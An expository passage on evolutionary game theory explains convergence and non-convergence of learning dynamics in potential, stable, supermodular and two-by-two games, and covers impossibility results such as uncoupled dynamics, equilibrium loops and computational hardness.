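A potential game has a function *f* of current play, called the potential, whose partial derivatives are the payoffs. When a few people switch from action *j* to action *i*, *f* changes at rate *F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ per person who switches, so every profitable switch raises *f*.

Each driver in a population chooses one of three roads, and the shares of drivers on them are *a*, *b* and *c*. A driver's payoff is minus the delay in minutes.

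| Road | Delay | Share at start | Delay at start | Share at equilibrium | Delay at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 30*a* | 1/3 | 20 | 1/2 | 25 |
| B | 20 + 10*b* | 1/2 | 25 | 1/2 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 1/6 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The potential is

*f* = −(10*a* + 15*a*² + 20*b* + 5*b*² + 30*c*).

The derivative of *f* with respect to *a* is −(10 + 30*a*), the payoff on road A, and the same holds for B and C. By the chain rule, *f* changes over time at rate Σ*ẋ*ᵢ*F*ᵢ, and positive correlation requires this sum to be positive whenever play is moving. The replicator and Smith dynamics take different paths, but both increase *f*, at rates of 11.8 and 33.3 respectively at the starting shares.

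Play cannot cycle, because a cycle would have to return to a lower value of *f*. Sandholm states the general theorem that in a potential game, play under any smooth dynamic with positive correlation can only approach rest points. If the rest points are isolated, as they are here, play converges to one of them. Payoff monotonicity implies positive correlation, so the theorem covers every payoff-monotone dynamic.

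The rest point need not be a Nash equilibrium unless every action is in use at the start. If nobody starts on road A, people who only imitate never discover it. They all end up on road B, which takes 30 minutes, although road A would take 10. If all three roads are in use at the start, the log-ratio argument given earlier shows that the limit must be a Nash equilibrium. The Smith, Brown–von Neumann–Nash and best-response dynamics don't need this condition, because their only rest points are Nash equilibria.

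In this example *f* is strictly concave, so the game has one equilibrium, and play reaches it from every start with all roads in use. The average delay rises from 24.2 minutes at the start, which is the lowest possible, to 25 at equilibrium, while *f* rises from −21.25 to −20. Each driver who moves from C to A saves time but slows everyone already on A. Sandholm shows that if each road has a toll equal to the delay that one more driver imposes on the others, the average payoff before tolls becomes the potential, so the drivers' own adjustments would lead to the lowest average delay.

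A game has a potential when players' effects on each other are symmetric. For example, if two routes share a bridge, an extra driver on either route delays drivers on the other by the same amount. Games in which matched players always receive the same payoff also have a potential, equal to half the average payoff.

Such games can have several equilibria. Suppose that people are matched at random within one population, and earn 1, 2 or 3 if both choose the first, second or third action, and nothing if their actions differ. The payoffs are *x*₁, 2*x*₂ and 3*x*₃, and

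*f* = ½(*x*₁² + 2*x*₂² + 3*x*₃²).

There are seven Nash equilibria, but only the three in which everyone chooses the same action are local maxima of *f*. Sandholm shows that only isolated local maxima are asymptotically stable. Play may not reach the highest maximum. If the shares start at 70%, 20% and 10%, the first action pays most and grows fastest, and its lead keeps growing. Every payoff-monotone dynamic then ends with everyone earning 1 instead of a possible 3. If at least 58% start with the third action, *f* starts above 0.5, its value when everyone uses the first action, so play can't end with everyone using the first action under any rule with positive correlation.

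### Stable games

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, study games in which switching tends to defeat its own purpose. As people move between actions, the actions they leave improve relative to the ones they adopt. Formally, a game is stable if, for any two states *x* and *y*,

Σ(*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)(*F*ᵢ(*y*) − *F*ᵢ(*x*)) ≤ 0.

A stable game is strictly stable if the sum is negative whenever the states differ. Sandholm later renamed stable games contractive. Other authors call them monotone, in which case the word describes the payoffs and not the learning rule. The road example is strictly stable, as is any game with a strictly concave potential.

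Rock-paper-scissors has no potential, because its incentives are cyclic, but it can still be stable. If a win is worth 2, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the sum in the definition is minus half the sum of the squared differences in shares, so the game is strictly stable. For example, when a population moves from equal shares to 60% rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors, the payoffs change from 1/3 each to −0.1, 1.1 and 0. Rock, which gained the most users, also lost the most payoff, and the sum is −0.063.

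The replicator dynamic converges to the equilibrium of a strictly stable game from every start with all actions in use. Let *x*\* be the equilibrium. As in the earlier proof for evolutionarily stable states, Σ*x*ᵢ\* ln *x*ᵢ rises whenever the proportions *x*\* would earn more than the population average. In a strictly stable game they would do so at every other state, because

Σ(*x*ᵢ\* − *x*ᵢ)*F*ᵢ(*x*) > Σ(*x*ᵢ\* − *x*ᵢ)*F*ᵢ(*x*\*) ≥ 0.

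The first inequality rearranges the definition of strict stability, and the second holds because *x*\* is a best response to itself.

Payoff monotonicity alone does not guarantee this result. A counterexample is the same rock-paper-scissors game with each action's growth rate before normalisation set to ln(1.1 + payoff). When almost everyone plays rock, paper's share grows at a rate of ln(3.1/1.1), or about 1.04, while scissors' shrinks at ln(1.1/0.1), or about 2.40, so the product of the three shares falls. The same happens when almost everyone plays paper or scissors, and play near the edge of the state space spends nearly all its time in such states. Play that starts close enough to the edge therefore moves ever closer to it and keeps cycling through the three actions, although play that starts near the equilibrium converges. In 2015, Sandholm described global convergence in stable games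 as an open question for imitative rules other than the replicator dynamic. This example shows that it does not hold for all payoff-monotone dynamics.

A rule can also converge in these games without being payoff-monotone. *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I* (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2022) studies players who add up each action's past payoffs and respond smoothly to the totals. The replicator dynamic has this form, and so does Friedman's linear dynamic as long as the same actions stay in use. Under mild technical conditions, their current play converges in every strictly stable game. If the game is stable but not strictly stable, the theorem guarantees only that the time average of play converges.

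### Why positive correlation is not enough in stable games

Hofbauer and Sandholm constructed a rule that satisfies positive correlation and rests only at Nash equilibria, yet fails to converge in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where wins and losses are equal. It modifies the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic by making people very reluctant to adopt an action, such as rock, when the action it beats, scissors, is doing well. The original dynamic converges in this game, but the modified one cycles forever from many starting points.

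In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the payoff vector is perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium in the state space. Positive correlation allows play to move in any direction within 90 degrees of the payoff vector, so play may drift toward the equilibrium or away from it. Under the modified rule, play drifts away often enough to keep cycling.

An additional condition, integrability, prevents this. It applies to rules in which people's choices depend on how each action's payoff compares with the average, but not on the action they currently use. Such a rule gives each action a weight, the rate at which people adopt it. For smooth weights, integrability requires that a small rise in action *j*'s payoff advantage over the average affect action *i*'s weight as much as the same rise in *i*'s advantage affects *j*'s weight. The modified rule fails this condition because the payoff of scissors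 affects the weight on rock, but the payoff of rock does not affect the weight on scissors. The original Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic satisfies it because each weight depends only on its own action's advantage, so both effects are zero.

The weights of an integrable rule are the partial derivatives of a single function of the payoff advantages. Hofbauer and Sandholm use that function to build a Lyapunov function. With it and a condition linking the weights to payoffs, which implies positive correlation, they prove convergence to the set of Nash equilibria in every stable game with smooth payoffs. For pairwise comparison rules such as the Smith dynamic, they instead require that the rate of switching to an action depend only on that action and the payoff gain.

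The results for rock-paper-scissors are as follows, with *m* for the average payoff and [*z*]₊ for the positive part of *z*.

| Rule | Lyapunov function | Wins larger than losses | Wins equal to losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Σ*x*ᵢ\* ln(*x*ᵢ\*/*x*ᵢ) | Converges | Circles forever |
| Best response | Highest payoff minus *m* | Converges | Converges |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | ½Σ[*F*ᵢ − *m*]₊² | Converges | Converges |
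| Smith | ½ΣΣ*x*ᵢ[*F*ⱼ − *F*ᵢ]₊² | Converges | Converges |

Under the best-response dynamic, the Lyapunov function shrinks at least exponentially. In the game with larger wins, it starts at 0.83 when the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and falls to at most 0.041 after three units of time.

### Zero-sum games at the boundary

Two-player zero-sum games are stable but not strictly stable, because the sum in the definition is always zero. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove more generally that a game cannot be strictly stable if each player role has its own population and payoffs depend only on what the *other* populations do. With two populations, the sum contains only products of one population's change and the other's, so reversing one population's change reverses the sign of the sum. Since stability requires the sum to be zero or less in both cases, it must be zero.

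Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005) point out in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* that a game with random matching between two populations is stable only if it is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Such a game is never strictly stable, so the replicator dynamic's convergence result for strictly stable games never applies to an experiment that randomly matches players in two fixed roles. In zero-sum games, current play may circle under the replicator dynamic, but it converges to the equilibrium set under the best-response, Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith dynamics.

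### Supermodular games

In a supermodular game, each player's actions are ordered from low to high, and when some players move up, moving up becomes more attractive to others, a property also called strategic complementarity. Suppose people search for trading partners with low, medium or high effort, counted as 0, 1 and 2, and let *e* be average effort. Moving from low to medium effort changes a person's payoff by *e* − 0.5, and moving from medium to high changes it by 2*e* − 3. All three outcomes in which everyone chooses the same effort are strict equilibria.

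Every supermodular game has a lowest and a highest equilibrium, both in pure strategies. If all players start at their lowest action and repeatedly switch to their lowest best response, they stop at the lowest equilibrium. Starting at the highest actions and switching to the highest best responses leads to the highest equilibrium. Repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions removes every action below the lowest equilibrium or above the highest. A payoff-monotone dynamic that starts with all actions in use therefore ends up between the two equilibria, and it converges if they coincide. For example, suppose a subsidy changes the two payoff gains above to *e* + 0.5 and 2*e* − 1.5. Low effort is then strictly dominated. Without it, *e* is at least 1, so high effort dominates medium effort, and everyone ends up choosing high.

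When the lowest and highest equilibria differ, the strongest general result is for people who choose a best response after small random shocks to their payoffs. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that, under a mild condition on how the actions are linked, play converges from almost every starting point, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume and arbitrarily small changes to the starting point can avoid them. The limits are equilibria of the game with shocks, which lie close to Nash equilibria when the shocks are small.

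The proof uses the order of the actions instead of a Lyapunov function. Suppose one population has at least as many people above each effort level as another does. Under noisy best responses, this remains true over time, because higher effort by others makes higher effort more attractive. Mathematicians had already shown that systems that preserve order in this way converge from almost all starting points.

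The replicator dynamic need not preserve order. Suppose low, medium and high effort give payoffs of roughly 0, 1 and 2 whatever others do. If half a population choose low and half choose high, the average payoff is 1 and the share choosing high grows at rate ½(2 − 1) = 0.5. If half choose medium and half choose high, the average is 1.5 and the share choosing high grows at rate 0.25. The first population soon has more people choosing high, although its effort started lower overall. The proof for noisy best responses therefore does not apply to the replicator dynamic, though the dynamic still converges in this example.

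Sandholm cites a result by Ulrich Berger for the best-response dynamic without shocks. In two-player supermodular games with diminishing returns, most paths converge to pure equilibria.

### The complete picture for two-by-two games

Every game with one population and two actions has a potential, and play in it converges. The share using the first action rises whenever that action pays more, and because this share can only move along a line, play cannot cycle.

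With two populations, let *p* and *q* be the shares of the row and column populations using their first action. Row's payoff advantage from its first action depends only on *q*, and column's depends only on *p*. Payoff monotonicity therefore determines whether each share rises or falls at every state, but not how fast. Leaving aside ties between payoffs, there are three cases:

| Structure | Nash equilibria | Payoff-monotone play with all actions in use at the start |
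|---|---|---|
| At least one player has a dominant action | One, strict | Converges to it |
| Coordination | Two strict, one mixed | Converges, usually to a strict equilibrium |
| Cyclic | One, mixed | Depends on the rule |

The first case follows from repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated actions. With ties, play may instead approach a continuum of equilibria, as in the earlier examples with weakly dominated actions.

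In a coordination game, both players want to match, or both want to differ. Relabelling one player's actions turns one case into the other. The battle of the sexes is a coordination game, and it also has a potential, equal to 10 if both players choose A, 10 if both choose B, 2 if only the column player chooses A, and 0 if only the row player does. When one player switches actions, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

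As noted earlier, the rule matters only when the two shares favour different strict equilibria. The populations then move in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on which one first makes the other want to turn back. Under the replicator dynamic,

*ṗ* = *p*(1 − *p*)(18*q* − 10) and *q̇* = *q*(1 − *q*)(18*p* − 8).

If *p* + *q* = 1, these two rates sum to zero, so play stays on that line and converges to the mixed equilibrium. If all actions are in use at the start, both populations end up choosing A when *p* + *q* is above 1 and B when it is below 1. For example, starting from *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.75 leads to A. But if the column population adjusts three times as fast, the same start leads to B, because the column population abandons A before the row population has moved far enough towards it.

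In a cyclic game, such as matching pennies, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Payoff monotonicity determines the direction in which play circles the equilibrium, but not whether it moves closer. In matching pennies, as shown earlier, the replicator dynamic follows closed loops, while Maynard Smith's version can spiral inward. Multiplying growth rates by the population's average payoff, instead of dividing by it, has the opposite effect. With 2 added to every payoff and *v* = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), the speed factors are 2 + *v* for row and 2 − *v* for column, and

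d/d*t* ln[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)] = −4*v*².

Play then spirals outward towards the boundary. All three rules are aggregate monotone, so even the strictest monotonicity condition does not determine whether play converges in a cyclic game.

The best-response dynamic converges in every cyclic two-by-two game. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the opponent's action, does not change that player's best responses. These two changes can turn any cyclic two-by-two game into a zero-sum game, where the best-response dynamic always converges to equilibrium.

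## Games and theorems that rule out general convergence

In two-by-two games, the time averages of replicator play approach an equilibrium even when play itself cycles. With three actions this can fail, and with more actions the frequency of every action that the equilibrium uses can fall toward zero. Several theorems show that no learning rule in certain broad classes, payoff-monotone or not, converges to equilibrium in every game.

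### Rock-paper-scissors with losses larger than wins

Suppose a single population plays rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2. The table gives the payoff to the action on the left.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium uses each action a third of the time. Against any opponent, the payoffs of the three actions add up to −1. Adding the three growth rates of the replicator dynamic therefore gives

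d/d*t* ln(*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃) = −1 − 3*m* = −(3/2) Σ(*x*ᵢ − 1/3)²,

where *m* is the average payoff. The right-hand side is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. The product of the shares keeps falling, so play spirals outwards until almost everyone uses the same action at any one time: rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again.

Play stays near each action about twice as long as it stayed near the previous one. When almost everyone plays rock, paper grows at rate 1 and scissors shrinks at rate 2. Suppose paper starts with a share of *e*⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%. It then takes about 10 units of time to become common. Scissors was still common at the start, because play had just moved from scissors to rock, but in those 10 units its share falls to about *e*⁻²⁰. Once almost everyone plays paper, scissors grows at rate 1 and takes about 20 units to recover. The next stay lasts about 40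 units, and each stay is about a thousand times as long as the one ten stays earlier.

The latest stay therefore always makes up about half of all the time so far, and it pulls the time average towards one action. At the end of each stay, the average is close to one of three points:

| Stay that has just ended | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| Paper | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 |
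| Scissors | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |

The average moves in a straight line from each point to the next, so it travels around a triangle forever. The link between averaged replicator play and the best-response dynamic implies that a new action becomes the best response to the average at each corner. Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, credits the result to Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Josef Hofbauer. They also showed that under the best-response dynamic, current play itself approaches the triangle from every starting point except the equilibrium.

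The average does not even become an approximate equilibrium. At every point on the triangle, a best response to the average earns 0, while the average mixture earns at most −2/7 against itself.

In this rock–paper–scissors game, current play does not converge under any smooth payoff-monotone dynamic if it starts away from the equilibrium with all actions in use. The only further assumption is that small payoff differences cause proportionate differences in growth rates. If play did converge, its limit would have to be the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, the difference between two actions' growth rates is approximately a positive multiple of their payoff difference, because the two differences always have the same sign. The rock–paper and paper–scissors differences add up to the rock–scissors difference, for both growth rates and payoffs, so all three multiples must be equal. Every such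 dynamic is therefore approximately the replicator dynamic at some constant speed near the equilibrium, and it drives play away.

The rule determines where play goes instead. If each action's growth rate before normalisation is *e* to the power of its payoff, the better of the two rare actions near the boundary grows at rate 1.72, while the worse shrinks at only 0.86. The boundary then repels play too, and play cycles forever in between. Experimenters have used unstable games of this kind to test whether people's play also cycles.

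### Shapley's game

Fictitious play brings time averages to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that it does not do so in general, using a game of this form:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players use each action a third of the time. If play starts at top–centre, where row earns 1, column does better by switching to right, and row then does better by switching to middle. If they keep switching in turn to better actions, play passes through top–right, middle–right, middle–left, bottom–left and bottom–centre, then returns to top–centre.

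A fictitious player responds to the opponent's whole record, so row keeps playing top until column has played right as often as centre. This takes longer each time, because the record keeps growing. If the length of a run eventually grows by a constant factor λ, equating the two counts at the moment of the switch gives

λ³ = λ² + 1,

so λ is about 1.466, and each run is about 47% longer than the last.

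The time averages therefore never converge. They move around a closed figure, the Shapley polygon, and the proportion of rounds in which a player has chosen each action swings between about 13% and 59%. One player or the other earns 1 in every round, and each player's average payoff stays between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 1/3 at the equilibrium.

### Games in which every equilibrium action dies out

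In both of these games the averages at least circle the equilibrium. Viossat constructed games with a unique Nash equilibrium in which, from almost every start, all the actions that the equilibrium uses die out. One is a game for a single population with six actions:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
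| **3** | −3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **4** | −4 | −4 | 3 | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| **5** | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| **6** | −1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | 1 | 0 |

Actions 1 to 3 form a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoff for a loss is −3, and actions 4 to 6 form one in which it is −5. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses actions 1 to 3 with equal probability. Against that mixture, the payoff is −2/3 for each of actions 1 to 3 and −5/3 for each of the others. An equal mixture of actions 4 to 6 is not an equilibrium, because its payoff against itself is −4/3, while switching to any of actions 1 to 3 would give −1.

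Under the best-response dynamic, while people are switching to some action *i*, another action can become the best response only if it pays more against *i* than *i* does. In column 4 of the table, only action 5 pays more against 4 than 4 does. Likewise, only 6 does better against 5, and only 4 does better against 6. So once people begin switching to 4, 5 or 6, they never switch back to 1, 2 or 3, and the shares of those three actions shrink exponentially.

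Play that starts among actions 1 to 3 also ends up in the other group. It cycles outwards towards a triangle with one corner at shares of 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. At that corner, action 4 would have a payoff of 11/13 and no other action would have a payoff above 0, so people start switching to action 4 before play gets there. The argument relies only on strict inequalities, so it also covers every symmetric game with similar enough payoffs.

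Viossat proved a corresponding result for the replicator dynamic in a seven-action game. The extra action does well when action 3 is common, and the last three actions do very well against the extra action, so play passes from the first three actions to the last three. If all actions are in use at the start, the equilibrium actions vanish from play unless the shares within the first three or within the last three are exactly equal. When they vanish, their time averages also go to zero.

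Games like this probably need at least five actions. If a two-player game's only equilibrium is pure, that equilibrium is strict and attracts nearby play. The equilibrium in these games must therefore use at least two actions, and play seems to need three others to cycle among. The equilibrium of the seven-action game also satisfies the standard refinements, so a theorist looking only at the payoff table would regard it as the clear solution.

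### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

A better learning rule might avoid these failures. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied uncoupled rules, in which a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. This class includes all the payoff-monotone dynamics described so far, as well as the best-response, Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. It also includes rules that do not favour better actions.

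The theorem concerns deterministic, continuous-time rules that are smooth and depend only on current play. Near an equilibrium, they must also bring play toward it from every direction at an exponential rate. No such rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game if it is uncoupled, meaning that each player's adjustment does not depend on the other players' payoffs. This is true even among games with only one equilibrium. If players knew each other's payoffs, they could move directly to that equilibrium.

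The proof uses a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player has two actions. Player 1 wants to choose a different action from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player earns *a* for choosing the first action when the next player chooses the second, 1 for the opposite combination, and 0 for matching. The value of *a* can differ between players. In equilibrium, player 1 uses the first action with probability *a*₃/(1 + *a*₃), which makes player 3 indifferent between the two actions. This probability depends only on player 3's payoffs, which player 1 cannot see.

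1. Let all three values of *a* be 1, so that everyone uses each action half the time at the equilibrium. Consider a state in which player 1 uses the first action with probability 52% and the others with probability 50%. This is not an equilibrium, because player 3 would gain by using the second action more.
2. If *a*₃ were 0.52/0.48, or about 1.083, this state would be the only equilibrium, and a convergent rule would have to rest there.
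3. Player 1 has the same payoffs in both games and sees the same current play. Under an uncoupled rule, player 1 must therefore stay put in the original game too.
4. The same argument works for any probability close to 50%. A small change in player 1's own strategy thus has no effect on player 1's rate of change, and the same is true of the other players.
5. These own effects add up to zero. By the volume argument given earlier for the replicator dynamic, play cannot close in on the equilibrium exponentially from every direction.

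The requirement of an exponential rate matters in some games. For example, Maynard Smith's version of the replicator dynamic is uncoupled and can converge slowly to the equilibrium of matching pennies. Convergence is harder to achieve in Jordan's game. A similar argument shows that player 1 must stay put whenever player 2 is at one half, so near the equilibrium each player's movement depends only on the next player's deviation. If all three players respond in proportion to small deviations, the equilibrium is unstable. Under the replicator dynamic, deviations oscillate and grow at a rate of 1/4, doubling about every 2.8 units of time.

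The theorem is consistent with the convergence results for special classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that knowing a game belongs to such a class gives a player information about the other players' payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for example, a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's.

### A loop of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules and asked whether any continuous, deterministic dynamic could converge in every game. They used a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had studied in 1986:

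| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

For both players, A weakly dominates B and C. In equilibrium, a player can use B only if the opponent never uses A, and can use C only if the opponent never uses C. Six pairs of pure actions meet these conditions: A–A, A–C, B–C, B–B, C–B and C–A. So do all mixtures between consecutive pairs, including those between C–A and A–A. The equilibria therefore form a six-sided loop.

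Milionis and colleagues use a strong definition of convergence. Every equilibrium must be a rest point, and there must be a Lyapunov function that falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They prove that no dynamic meets this definition in the game above.

Their proof uses algebraic topology, but the main idea is simple. The set of all strategy profiles has no holes, so a disc can fill the loop. As the dynamic moves the points of the disc, the edge stays fixed because it consists of equilibria. Under the strong definition, all play eventually comes within any chosen distance of the loop, so the whole disc must end up inside a thin tube around it. This is impossible, because a disc whose edge runs once around the tube cannot fit inside it without tearing, and a continuous dynamic does not tear the disc.

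The same obstacle arises for approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than some small ε by switching. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) found that the approximate equilibria of this game still surround a hole for ε up to about 0.09, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For smaller ε, the hole also remains in every game with sufficiently similar payoffs, so the result doesn't depend on exact ties. However, the result requires every approximate equilibrium to be a rest point of the learning rule, which is a strong requirement because players at an approximate equilibrium may still gain by switching.

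In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to local equilibria in games with continuous choices. They show that giving a deterministic rule some memory does not generally remove the obstacle. Rules that randomise, jump or converge to one selected equilibrium can avoid it.

### Convergent dynamics that are too hard to compute

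A dynamic that always moves straight towards one equilibrium, chosen in advance, converges to an equilibrium from every start in every game. Biggar and colleagues use this example to show how much the theorem of Milionis and colleagues depends on its definition of convergence. In the game with the loop, this dynamic fails the strong definition because play that starts next to one of the other equilibria moves away from it. Almost all two-player games are non-degenerate and so have finitely many equilibria. In these games, the dynamic can also meet the strong definition.

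This dynamic is neither uncoupled nor payoff-monotone. In the battle of the sexes, suppose the chosen equilibrium has both players playing A. Players who start close to B must then move towards A, although B gives each of them a higher payoff. The dynamic also assumes that someone has already found an equilibrium, which is the hard part of the problem.

Biggar and colleagues make this objection precise by asking whether players could compute each *step* of a convergent dynamic quickly, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. They allow the number of steps to be enormous. A single step of the straight-line dynamic gives a line that contains an equilibrium, and a fast algorithm can then find an equilibrium on that line. So if players could compute the steps quickly in every game, they could also find equilibria quickly. P, the class of problems with fast algorithms,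 would then equal PPAD, a class in which finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ.

A second family of dynamics divides the strategy space into slices and moves play towards a different equilibrium in each one, changing direction gradually near the borders. If its steps could be computed quickly, one could tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium by checking whether the direction of movement at a random point leads straight to an equilibrium. Deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, so every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm.

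They conjecture that if any dynamic converges to equilibrium in every game and its steps are always easy to compute, then P equals PPAD. They prove a weaker statement for dynamics with a Lyapunov function. If both the steps and the function were easy to compute, then local search, which repeatedly moves to a better neighbouring solution, could solve every problem in PPAD. Experts consider this unlikely too.

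The full conjecture may be hard to prove. Biggar and colleagues show that, unless P = PPAD, it cannot be proved by the natural strategy of querying the supposed dynamic at various points and using the answers to find an equilibrium. An adversary can answer every query with a tiny step of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, which anyone could have computed, and afterwards describe a convergent dynamic that fits all the answers.

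### Rules that respond to trends

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem assumes that players respond only to current play. Players who also track how their payoffs have been changing can do better. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) studies such higher-order rules. In one example, a player keeps a running average of each action's payoff and uses the gap between the current payoff and that average to estimate the trend. The player then responds to a forecast, the current payoff plus a multiple of the gap.

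Forecasting removes the overshooting that makes play circle in matching pennies. Suppose column shows heads 51% of the time and this share is falling fast. Heads still gives row a slightly higher payoff, but tails has the higher forecast payoff, so row moves towards tails before column's share passes one half. Play near the equilibrium then spirals inwards. Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan had earlier shown that a rule of this type also converges in Jordan's game.

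These rules are still uncoupled but no longer payoff-monotone, because they sometimes lower the probability of the action with the higher *current* payoff. Toonsi and Shamma show that for any isolated equilibrium in which every action is played with positive probability, some higher-order rule converges to it from nearby starting points. But each rule in their family fails for some rescaling of the payoffs in Jordan's game. A rule that converges to the mixed equilibrium of a two-by-two coordination game must be internally unstable, which in their view makes it a poor model of learning.

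### Random search with memory

Players can also search for an equilibrium at random. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2005) again considered uncoupled rules, but this time the players move in separate rounds and can choose at random.

Players who remember only the last round may fail to find even a pure equilibrium. One example is a version of matching pennies in which the winner earns 1, the loser earns 0, and each player has a third action. If both players use the third action, both earn 1. If only one player uses it, that player earns 0 and the other earns 1. The only pure equilibrium is for both to use the third action.

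At every pair of actions, at least one player is already best responding. That player has to repeat the same action, because the opponent's payoffs, which the player doesn't know, could make the current pair the only pure equilibrium. When column uses the third action, all of row's actions give row a payoff of 1, so row is always best responding and never moves. The same is true of column when row uses the third action. Play that starts elsewhere therefore never reaches the equilibrium.

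Remembering two rounds is enough for play to reach a pure equilibrium with probability one, and stay there, in every game that has one. If everyone's last action was the same as the one before, each player whose action was a best response repeats it. Otherwise, players choose an action at random. Convergence can be slow. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions. If only one is an equilibrium, they have to play it by chance twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average.

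For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell let players search in blocks of rounds. When everyone has repeated a whole block exactly, each player checks whether their own frequencies in the block are close to a best response to the others' frequencies. If so, the player repeats the block again, and otherwise chooses at random. What converges depends on what players can remember:

- Under this rule, each player's time average converges to an approximate equilibrium. The joint frequencies may not, because the players are repeating a fixed sequence together.
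- Small random delays break up the synchronised sequence, and then the joint frequencies converge to an approximate equilibrium too.
- If players remember only a fixed number of past rounds, no rule makes *current play* converge to an approximate equilibrium in every game. It can converge if players are able to store a successful block permanently and then randomise according to its frequencies.

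All three results give up exact equilibrium, and the search can take extremely long. Suppose that two players have two actions each, with payoffs between −1 and 1, and the rule must get within 0.2 of a best response in every such game. The bound in the proof then requires blocks of about 40 rounds. Two players choosing at random have about a one in 10²⁴ chance of repeating a given block of that length. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved that, for any uncoupled rule, the number of rounds needed to reach an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players in the worst case.

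Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed a more natural kind of search in 2003. Each player has a hypothesis about how the others behave and plays a noisy best response to it. If later play contradicts the hypothesis, the player draws a new one at random. Play is close to equilibrium most of the time, but it never settles, because players keep rejecting correct hypotheses after chance runs of misleading evidence. Players choose better actions more often while their hypotheses are accurate, but a new hypothesis can move a player towards worse actions, so the process as a whole is not payoff-monotone.

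Foster and Young later proposed regret testing, which works even for players who see only their own payoffs. A player keeps the same mixed strategy for a long period while occasionally trying other actions, then draws a new strategy at random if one of those actions did clearly better. Yakov Babichenko showed that no rule based on such limited information leads to pure equilibria in almost all games that have them, although such rules can lead to approximate equilibria (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026, *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*).

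The two search rules of Hart and Mas-Colell are not payoff-monotone either, because a searching player chooses bad actions as often as good ones. Hart and Mas-Colell argue that a general convergence result needs this freedom to experiment. Even forbidding players to use the action that currently pays least is too restrictive. In Jordan's game each player has only two actions, so a player who never uses the worse one always uses the better one. This is the best-response dynamic, which does not converge to the game's equilibrium.

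## Learning with persistent noise

Under many of the rules described so far, mistakes disappear. With exponential weighting, for example, the probability of an action that keeps yielding a lower payoff than another goes to zero. People often go on choosing worse actions, though less often when the loss in payoff is larger. If players keep making such payoff-sensitive mistakes, current play converges in some games where the replicator dynamic cycles forever, but usually to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

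### The logit rule

The most common model of payoff-sensitive mistakes is the logit rule. A player chooses action *i* with probability

*e* to the power of *F*ᵢ/η, divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions,

where η > 0 is the noise level. The log ratio of two actions' probabilities equals their payoff difference divided by η. With a payoff gap of 1 and η = 1, the odds are *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and the player chooses the better of two actions 73.1% of the time. With η = 0.25 the odds are about 55 to 1, and the figure is 98.2%. As η falls to zero the rule approaches exact best response, and as η grows it approaches equal probabilities.

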